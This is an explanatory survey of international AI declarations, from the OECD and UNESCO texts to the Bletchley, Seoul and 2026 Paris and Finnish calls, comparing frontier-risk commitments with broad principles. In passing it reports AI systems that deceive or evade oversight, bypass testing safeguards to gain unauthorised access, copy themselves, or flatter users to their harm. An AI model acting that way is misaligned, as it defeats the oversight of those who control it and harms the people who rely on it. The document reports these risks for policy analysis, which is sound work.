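# International AI Declarations: Frontier and Catastrophic Risk versus Broad Principles

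## What is an international AI declaration, and what do "frontier" and "catastrophic" mean in one?

An international AI declaration is a statement that several governments adopt or endorse together about what they want or fear from artificial intelligence. It creates political expectations but no legal obligations. A broad-principles declaration sets general aims for all AI, such as fairness, transparency, human rights, access and growth. The best-known example is the 2019 OECD Principles, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies. A frontier-focused declaration makes its main commitments about the few most capable models and the gravest harm they might cause. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, was the first prominent one.

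Several of these texts came out of a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023 and continued in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, Paris on 10–11 February 2025, and New Delhi in February 2026. Governments have also issued declarations outside the series, including the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. The Paris Call is separate from the statement of the 2025 Paris summit.

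### Declarations, treaties and UN resolutions

According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states use the word "declaration" for several kinds of instrument, which are legally binding only if the parties intended to create binding obligations. The 1984 Joint Declaration, in which the United Kingdom and China agreed on the future of Hong Kong, was a treaty, whereas the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development was a statement of aspirations.

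According to the guide, a treaty in the general sense must meet four conditions: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties; they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties; international law governs the instrument; and it is in writing. AI declarations fail the first condition. The Bletchley text, for instance, has no clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, all of which are common in treaties. AI companies also signed the Paris Call of 2026 alongside governments, and a company has no power to make a treaty, whatever the wording.

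Canada signed both a declaration and a treaty at the 2025 Paris summit. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that the declaration covered human rights, accessibility and transparency in AI, and that the treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. After signing a treaty, a state normally still has to ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding, often after a vote in parliament. The declaration needed no ratification, so Canada's endorsement was complete the day it signed.

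A UN General Assembly resolution is closer to a declaration in legal weight and differs mainly in who backs it. The Assembly is a permanent body that adopts resolutions under fixed rules of procedure, and all 193 member states have a vote. A summit declaration comes from the governments that the host invited and persuaded to support it. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, note that UN resolutions generally do not bind states but may serve as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice over time out of a sense of legal obligation.

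Declarations can also, in principle, gain legal force as customary law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was both a declaration and a General Assembly resolution. Its drafters did not mean it to bind anyone, but its provisions may have reflected customary law or gained that force later, according to the United Nations guide. It would be hard to argue that any AI declaration has gained such force, because they are all fairly recent and governments that take care to avoid legal language give little evidence that they feel legally obliged.

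### What an endorsement commits a government to

Lawyers have some trouble naming the force a declaration has when it isn't legally binding. Canada's justice department says a declaration may have "political or moral force". *Declarations*, an entry in the UN's thesaurus, describes an act that lacks the binding force of a legal norm but still expresses "a commitment of will". *Soft Law* (Thuerer, 2009) describes such commitments as "more than just policy statements but less than law".

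A government that endorses a declaration need not change its own law, and it faces no court case or penalty if it then does nothing. But other governments, journalists and opposition parties can quote the text back at it, and its own officials can cite the text when they ask for money or a mandate. After Canada signed the Paris Call, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements signal a government's approach but do not replace regulation (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He did not object to the content, but said the text would not work without regulators to follow it up.

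How much a government has promised also depends on the wording of each clause. Some clauses record a belief ("we affirm"). Others concern the signatories' own conduct, as when the governments at Bletchley "resolve to support" a network of scientific research. A third kind contains requests to others. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, consists largely of requests to companies, governments, regional organisations and the UN's member states. A leader who endorsed it called for mandatory testing of models before release but did not undertake to legislate for it. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call did not create a UN agency or a compulsory testing regime. Promises are weakened further by qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and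 "as appropriate", which together occur five times in the fairly short Bletchley Declaration.

"Signing" is a loose term here. Under Justice Canada's definition, conferences and international bodies approve declarations, and states do not sign or ratify them. The Bletchley text ends with a list of "the countries represented", which New Zealand joined almost a year later. The Call for Control ends with 22 named politicians, two of them from Finland. Journalists call all of this signing, and "signatory" is a convenient word for any government or organisation that has signed, adopted or endorsed a declaration, as long as it is not taken to imply a legal act.

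### Why governments choose soft law

Declarations are a form of soft law, meaning international norms that are not legally binding but that states intend as a guide to conduct. Political scientists measure how soft a norm is along three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly the text binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how far the parties hand interpretation, enforcement or further rule-making to a third party such as a court. These dimensions can vary independently, so a voluntary code can be more precise than a binding treaty. AI declarations are low on obligation and delegation, and differ from one another mainly in precision.

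Soft law has several advantages for governments. They can agree faster because they don't have to work out the consequences of a breach or get the text through a parliament. The signatories at Bletchley wrote that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and a government that believes this has good reason to avoid detailed binding rules that it may soon want to rewrite. Soft law also intrudes less on sovereignty. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, leaves room for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Soft law also makes compromise possible between parties that would never accept the same binding rules, and the United States and China both appear on the Bletchley list. Companies can join soft-law agreements as well, which matters because private firms build most of the systems in question.

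A voluntary declaration is less credible than a binding agreement, because a government that accepts a legal duty gives others more reason to believe it. Ku and Diehl give this as one reason for preferring hard law, though they stress that states choose the form deliberately and that every form has drawbacks. Sceptics add that states tend to sign up to what they would have done anyway, in which case the agreement changes nothing. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, whereas much of the literature treats soft law as either a substitute for hard law or a step towards it. A government might, for example, back a voluntary text on AI to head off a binding one. A new declaration is therefore not necessarily progress towards a treaty, even where its supporters present it that way.

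### Frontier AI, catastrophic and severe risk, loss of control

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, though the exact wording varies. The Bletchley Declaration applies the term to "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". These include foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many uses. The declaration also includes some narrow systems, built for a single purpose, if their capabilities could cause harm.

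The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the frontier is a fixed level of capability, and more models reach it every year, including cheap ones. If it refers to whenever somebody reads the text, the frontier moves and always includes only the leading models. Most people use the term in the second sense, but then a model can leave the frontier because a better one has appeared, without becoming any less dangerous. The leaders who endorsed the Call for Control in 2026 used "frontier AI models" without defining it.

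Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, for example from AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The governments at Bletchley saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as catastrophic, or how likely such harm was. Because the sentence claims only "potential", a government could accept it while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, which presumably made it easier to agree on.

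The 2024 Seoul texts use the term "severe risk" for the gravest harms from frontier models. It is unclear whether this means the same as "catastrophic risk" or sets a lower bar. One way to define it would be to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that is meant to trigger extra safeguards or a joint response. Klovig Skelton (2024) reported in Computer Weekly that 27 governments and the European Union committed in Seoul to developing shared risk thresholds for frontier models. The commitment did not itself set any thresholds.

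Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, a conference summary, treats loss of control, misuse, accidents and wider effects on society as separate risks, and describes loss of control as cases where AI systems "may deceive humans or evade oversight". The Bletchley Declaration refers more cautiously to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what people want it to do.

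By September 2026, the leaders behind the Call for Control could point to AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such an episode may last hours and end when somebody notices, so it is not necessarily a full loss of control. The Paris Call's signatories promised early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as quoted by Global News, a phrase broad enough to cover both brief and lasting failures.

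### Five questions for reading a declaration

The Bletchley declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", an outcome to prevent that a small class of models might bring about. The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), whose text the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released, includes the priority "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides", which is about spreading a benefit and applies to AI of any kind. Whole documents are harder to sort than single phrases, and five questions help.

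1. Which systems does the text cover? The answer may be all AI, or only models above some level of ability. A missing definition leaves each signatory free to supply its own.

2. Which harms does it name? Evaluations under the Paris Call are to look especially at cyberattacks, at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and at loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Paris summit statement of 2025 deals instead with matters such as unequal access, concentrated markets, jobs and energy use.

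3. Whom does it address? Governments may be making promises for themselves, or asking companies and international bodies to act. Those with the most to do may not have signed.

4. What action does it promise? Some promises are easy to check. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository, and in time anyone will be able to see whether it exists. They also agreed to study a new mechanism for international cooperation, and a study can satisfy that promise without any mechanism.

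5. What follow-up does it set? This could be a date, a report or a body with the job of checking. The governments at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The Call for Control remains open to further endorsements, but its authors fixed no date for reviewing progress.

Most declarations mix the language of frontier and catastrophic risk with that of broad principles, so few belong wholly to one category. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) compared the Bletchley Declaration's general concerns, which include human rights, fairness and privacy, with earlier agreements such as the OECD Principles. It found that every concern except manipulated or deceptive content had appeared before, and that the attention to frontier AI was new. Safety language also appears in broad statements such as the 2025 Paris statement, whose priorities include the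 phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The leaders behind the Call for Control wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

Classifying a declaration is therefore a matter of emphasis, which is clearer from the commitments than from the preamble, where governments tend to put whatever each of them needs to see. The opening paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration could belong to a broad-principles text, but its agenda for cooperation is about frontier risk. The 2025 Paris statement has six main priorities, of which one includes safety but none singles out frontier models.

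## What do the declarations of broad principles say?

Governments adopted the first international declaration of broad principles for AI in 2019 and have added several more since. All the main texts include safety among their aims, alongside others such as fairness, human rights, transparency or growth. Their safety clauses mostly apply to any AI system, from a program that sorts job applications to the most capable model in the world. A few clauses go further and address shutting systems down or irreversible decisions, and one set of principles, from the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023, is entirely about advanced AI.

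### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD Principles are the core of a longer text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the organisation describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to the OECD (2019), a group of experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare the Recommendation, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. The first 42 countries to adopt it were the 36 OECD members of the time and six others, including Argentina and Brazil (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). By July 2021, 46 governments had adopted it, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. China, India and Russia were not among them.

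Five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. It should respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. It should be transparent and explainable, and it should be robust, secure and safe. Those who develop or operate it should be accountable for how it works. Five recommendations to governments cover research funding, infrastructure and data, regulation, the training of workers, and international cooperation.

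Under the 2019 safety principle, a system should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. Using a model to help design a weapon is a foreseeable misuse, so the wording covers it. But the adherents did not mention that case specifically or place any extra duty on the developers of more capable systems. They had little reason to in 2019, because the chatbots that made governments worry about general-purpose models were still more than three years away.

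The adherents updated the OECD principles in May 2024 to take account of new technology and policy, according to the OECD's overview. They added a clause to the safety principle that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely take out of service an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The 2019 version had nothing so specific. The new clause is the closest the OECD text comes to addressing loss of control, because it covers a system's own behaviour as well as misuse by people.

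The clause is still modest. It does not specify who decides what is appropriate, and it includes no test of whether the off switch works. It also assumes that people will notice the undesired behaviour in time, which those who worry about loss of control doubt. The operator of a customer-service chatbot could satisfy the clause by being able to take the chatbot offline.

OECD committees report to the organisation's governing council on how adherents apply the text. An implementation report by the OECD (2024) assessed how far governments had carried out the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant. It included a survey of adherents' views on the main risks of advanced AI systems, although the principles do not treat these systems separately from other AI. The OECD's definition of an AI system is also used well beyond its members, including by the Council of Europe, whose AI convention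 is a binding treaty.

The G20, a group of large economies, took up the OECD principles within weeks. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8–9 June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their statement. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* describes them as non-binding and drawn from the OECD Recommendation. This extended support for the principles to China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD. In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles, which are mostly about other people's conduct, but only "takes note of" the five recommendations about governments' own policies. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging it without approving it.

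The G20 ministers went slightly further in 2020. Their text, in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, expresses support for both sections of the 2019 annex, and each government committed to advancing the principles "in accordance with national priorities". The follow-up was a list of examples of national policies. A government could supply a flattering example and leave out the rest, and the ministers assigned nobody to check. The 2019 annex lacks the OECD's clause on overriding systems because it predates that clause.

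### The UNESCO Recommendation

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It was the first AI text with nearly worldwide backing, although the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

The UNESCO Recommendation is much longer than the OECD text, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including health, culture and the environment. Many of the principles are familiar, such as fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety and security. It gives more space than the OECD text to dignity, cultural diversity, gender equality and damage to ecosystems. UNESCO's members chose not to adopt a single definition of AI. The Recommendation covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which includes frontier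 models and nearly all other AI systems.

Two of the Recommendation's provisions are stricter than anything in the OECD Principles. Governments agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating citizens on their general behaviour. They also agreed that a human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. A government could cite the second rule against giving an AI system control of a power grid or a weapon, for example. But the rule covers decisions that people knowingly delegate, so it is less useful when a model does something nobody assigned to it. The Recommendation also has no separate provisions for highly capable models.

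Member states are supposed to report every four years on what they have done. UNESCO also developed two tools to help them. One is a readiness assessment, which a country uses to review its laws, institutions and skills. The other is an ethical impact assessment, for judging a particular system before and after a public body starts using it. Both are voluntary, and neither involves testing what a frontier model can do.

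### The Hiroshima Process

Under Japan's presidency, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The principles are voluntary and general, much like the OECD's, but they focus on "advanced AI systems". These include the most capable foundation models and generative systems, which produce text, images and other content.

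The principles are for the organisations that develop these systems. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after releasing a model, publish what it can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the model from theft. The code of conduct lists dangers that developers should consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. No other text in this group is as specific about grave harm. The G7 code also goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention self-copying models.

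Yet the code of conduct has no capability threshold, and a company that finds one of the listed dangers must decide for itself how much mitigation is enough. Its passages on protecting personal data and directing AI at problems such as climate change could appear in any broad declaration. It is fair to say that the code focuses on frontier AI but sets broad requirements.

The G7 did at least set up public follow-up. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a common OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. But political interest in the process seems to have faded. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine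 declarations at Évian, and the one on AI that the paper describes in detail concerned children's safety online.

### The General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two general resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the drafting of resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July, on capacity-building, which means helping countries, mainly poorer ones, gain the skills, data and computing power to use and assess AI. Each resolution had well over a hundred co-sponsors, and the United States and China supported each other's texts.

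Safety is more prominent in the American-led resolution. It encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction before systems are deployed, and calls on them to stop using AI that is impossible to operate in line with international human rights law. The risks it addresses are mainly to rights, privacy and reliable information. The Chinese-led resolution is about access: training, infrastructure, knowledge sharing, and a business environment that does not discriminate against developing countries. Neither resolution sets a separate standard for the most advanced models or creates a body to check on progress. Both cover only civilian uses.

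The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 is broader still. Governments adopted it as an annex to the Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation. AI is the last of its five objectives, after digital access, the digital economy, online safety and human rights, and data. On AI, governments favoured a risk-based approach and a larger role for developing countries. The principles add little to the earlier texts, but the follow-up was new. Member states agreed in the Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular global meeting on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They also agreed to review the Compact as a whole at the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

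### The BRICS statement

BRICS is a group of emerging economies that has grown from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa to eleven members. Its leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. According to D'Auria, three partner countries (Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba) also endorsed it.

BRICS leaders wanted global governance to reduce risks and to meet the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", a common term for developing countries. They opened the statement by listing the qualities such governance should have, including respect for sovereignty and national regulation, a focus on development, accessibility, inclusion, the protection of personal data, and safety. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reported that they called for open-source AI, the worldwide sharing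 of technology and knowledge, and UN leadership. Much of the follow-up therefore depends on the UN.

Little of this contradicts the OECD Principles, and Brazil has endorsed both. But the call for open-source AI is in tension with the OECD's 2024 clause on taking systems out of service. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can keep a copy, and no government or company can withdraw them all. This appeals to countries without a large AI industry because nobody can cut off their access, but it is also the main objection for anyone worried about the open release of a model that helps to make weapons. A general commitment to both safety and openness does not establish which takes priority when they conflict.

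### How far do such principles agree?

Researchers began counting shared principles before most of these texts existed. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched systematically for documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, collected 84, and coded the principles in each. The issuers included governments, international bodies, companies, professional associations and research institutes.

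"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" reviews 84 documents and groups their principles into eleven. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six. The documents also agreed less than these counts suggest, because they differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. For example, "fairness" could mean removing bias from data in one document and sharing AI's economic benefits in another.

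Non-maleficence is the category that matters for grave risk. Jobin and colleagues found that it mostly consisted of general calls for safety and security, with some documents naming specific dangers such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. The count of 60 is therefore evidence that many organisations opposed harm, but it shows very little about how they regarded catastrophe. The sample was heavily weighted towards rich countries and included no documents from Africa or South America apart from those of international organisations.

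Later reviews have found much the same pattern. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found fairness in all of them, safety and security in 81 per cent, and human control of technology in 69 per cent. Human control usually meant that a person could review an automated decision or opt out of it, rather than that people could stop a powerful system. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) extended the count to 200 documents. Transparency again came first, and a category that combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness came second. Safety ranks higher than in the 2019 study, but that may be because the category is broader, so the higher rank is weak evidence of growing concern.

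### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the two bodies promised in the Compact through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and writes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

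The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven topics for it, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others are capacity gaps, social and economic implications, compatibility between different countries' rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software and models. Frontier AI is not a separate topic.

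Neither body can make rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that they exist to help governments coordinate and reach consensus on some issues while avoiding others. Military AI is explicitly outside their remit, and Chatham House asks what this means for dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications. This question matters especially for grave risk, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them. A discussion limited to civilian uses covers only part of the danger.

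The Panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lag behind. It also finds that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, and it documents links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The risks it identifies include cyberattacks, discrimination and a "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

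Grave risk has thus been brought into the UN process more by the scientists than by the governments' own principles. The Panel also described a dilemma in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because, they said, these would politicise the Panel's work. That probably helps the Panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it leaves the hardest step, turning findings into rules, to a meeting that has no power to make rules.

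### What the 2026 Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. All 193 member states were invited but evidently not all attended, although Tanner and colleagues write that all of them took part. The United States participated at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

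Governments did not negotiate a declaration. The main product was an 18-page summary by the two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out on 8 September. A summary of this kind records what its writers heard and does not bind the participants, even politically, in the way that endorsing a text would. The Co-Chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

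1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them needs sustained investment.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout a system's life.
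4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four mentions weapons, loss of control or the most capable models, although there were calls to address such risks. Secretary-General António Guterres gave the meeting four priorities, which the IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or abilities of AI that governments would rule out altogether. Civil society groups asked the Co-Chairs to include red lines in their summary, among them a prohibition on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

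The consultations before the meeting help explain the result. More than 1,500 written submissions came in over six months, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. Governments may still have thought safety important, but seen the UN as a better place to ask for computing power than to regulate American and Chinese companies. "Safety" in a ranking exercise could also mean anything from child protection to the control of superintelligence.

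Even the third area of convergence looks doubtful. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns examined governments' statements to the meeting and found no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded their approach in international human rights law. This pattern suggests that the Co-Chairs' wording hides a difference in priorities, though a country can leave human rights out of a short speech without opposing them. The three scholars thought universal access to AI was the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. They found that the statements offered very little on preventing AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

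Participants in a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues mostly viewed the Dialogue constructively, and several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives such a meeting legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. On the opening day, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments and companies to move ahead in smaller coalitions rather than wait for all 193 members to agree (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026).

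The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

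## What did the Bletchley and Seoul declarations say, and who signed them?

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union made joint promises about frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, agreed on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the British summit at Bletchley Park. The G7, a much smaller group, had published its Hiroshima code for developers two days earlier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, governments adopted three more texts and sixteen companies made a separate set of promises. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the Seoul texts.

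### The Bletchley Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs, and the word "frontier" first appears in the fourth. In the opening paragraph, the signatories affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and welcome earlier work on growth, human rights and public trust. They then note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and hope it will help with food security, clean energy and biodiversity. The third paragraph, on the risks of everyday AI, lists issues that governments need to address, including transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy, and adds the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. The signatories call all of these issues "critically important".

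The fourth paragraph defines frontier AI. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week after it that the meaning of the term had been "a contentious issue" beforehand (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). When four AI companies launched an industry body in July 2023, they defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the term left existing models out of regulation altogether, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The governments wrote "match or exceed" instead, so the best models already on sale in 2023 counted as frontier AI, but Strait's objection still applied to less capable models.

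The same paragraph names misuse and problems of control as the two sources of grave harm, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the main areas of concern. The signatories treated disinformation as an existing risk that frontier systems "may amplify". The paragraph then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is the strongest wording in the Declaration but milder than the host's language six days earlier. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Declaration mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Its signatories also drew a modest conclusion from the warning, that it was "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and the actions that might address them.

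In the fifth paragraph, governments promise to address the broad range of AI risks through existing international forums. For frontier risks, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, bring in more countries and "as appropriate act", including at further summits. They also recognise the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

In the sixth paragraph, the signatories welcome policies that could help poorer countries build up their AI skills and close the digital divide, but they set no target and offer no money. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme at the summit, separately from the declaration, that would work mainly with innovators and institutions in Africa.

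The Declaration's seventh paragraph says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. Governments "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. No company signed the Declaration, so a developer that published no such plans would not have broken a promise.

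The agenda for frontier risk has two parts. The first is to identify risks that worry all the signatories and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country makes its own. These would include more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government. In the last two paragraphs, the signatories also support an international research network, a continuing global dialogue and another meeting in 2024.

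Four of the ten paragraphs never mention frontier AI, four are almost entirely about it, and two are mixed. Bias and privacy each appear once, in the same list, while development comes up repeatedly. On these broader issues, the signatories mainly welcomed work already going on elsewhere, and kept their new activities for frontier AI.

The discussions at Bletchley produced suggestions that are not in the Declaration. The chair's summary records suggestions that voluntary commitments should eventually become law, that governments should treat some models as dangerous until developers prove them safe, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Clifford told the committee that the Declaration had to stay "relatively high-level", and that open-source models and how broadly to define "safety" were among the big questions it left unanswered.

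### The 28 countries and the EU

The signatories, besides the European Union, were:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
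- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Clifford pointed out that the original group covered a majority of the world's population and economic output. The group still included only a small share of the world's governments, and Russia was not in it. Everyone on the list had accepted an invitation to a meeting about frontier safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence of worldwide opinion than a UN General Assembly vote would be.

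### Why the host limited the summit to frontier AI

The British government explained its choice in its *AI Safety Summit* introduction (2023). It expected that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones, and that even their developers would sometimes struggle to predict what the models could do. By default, a wide range of people, including hostile ones, would be able to use them. The government thought the dangers most likely to arise at the frontier were misuse, for instance in a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control. It also allowed for narrow systems to be included, because nobody could be sure how general the riskiest AI would be.

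Clifford said in evidence to the committee that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment generally meant more capable models, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do in a field such as biology. This was a reason to hold the summit before the next generation of models came out.

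The government acknowledged that AI caused other kinds of harm, including misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. It argued that the best way to deal with them was through each country's own policies and existing international processes, such as the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. In other words, it saw frontier safety as a gap that the broad-principles texts had left, and did not want to repeat their work.

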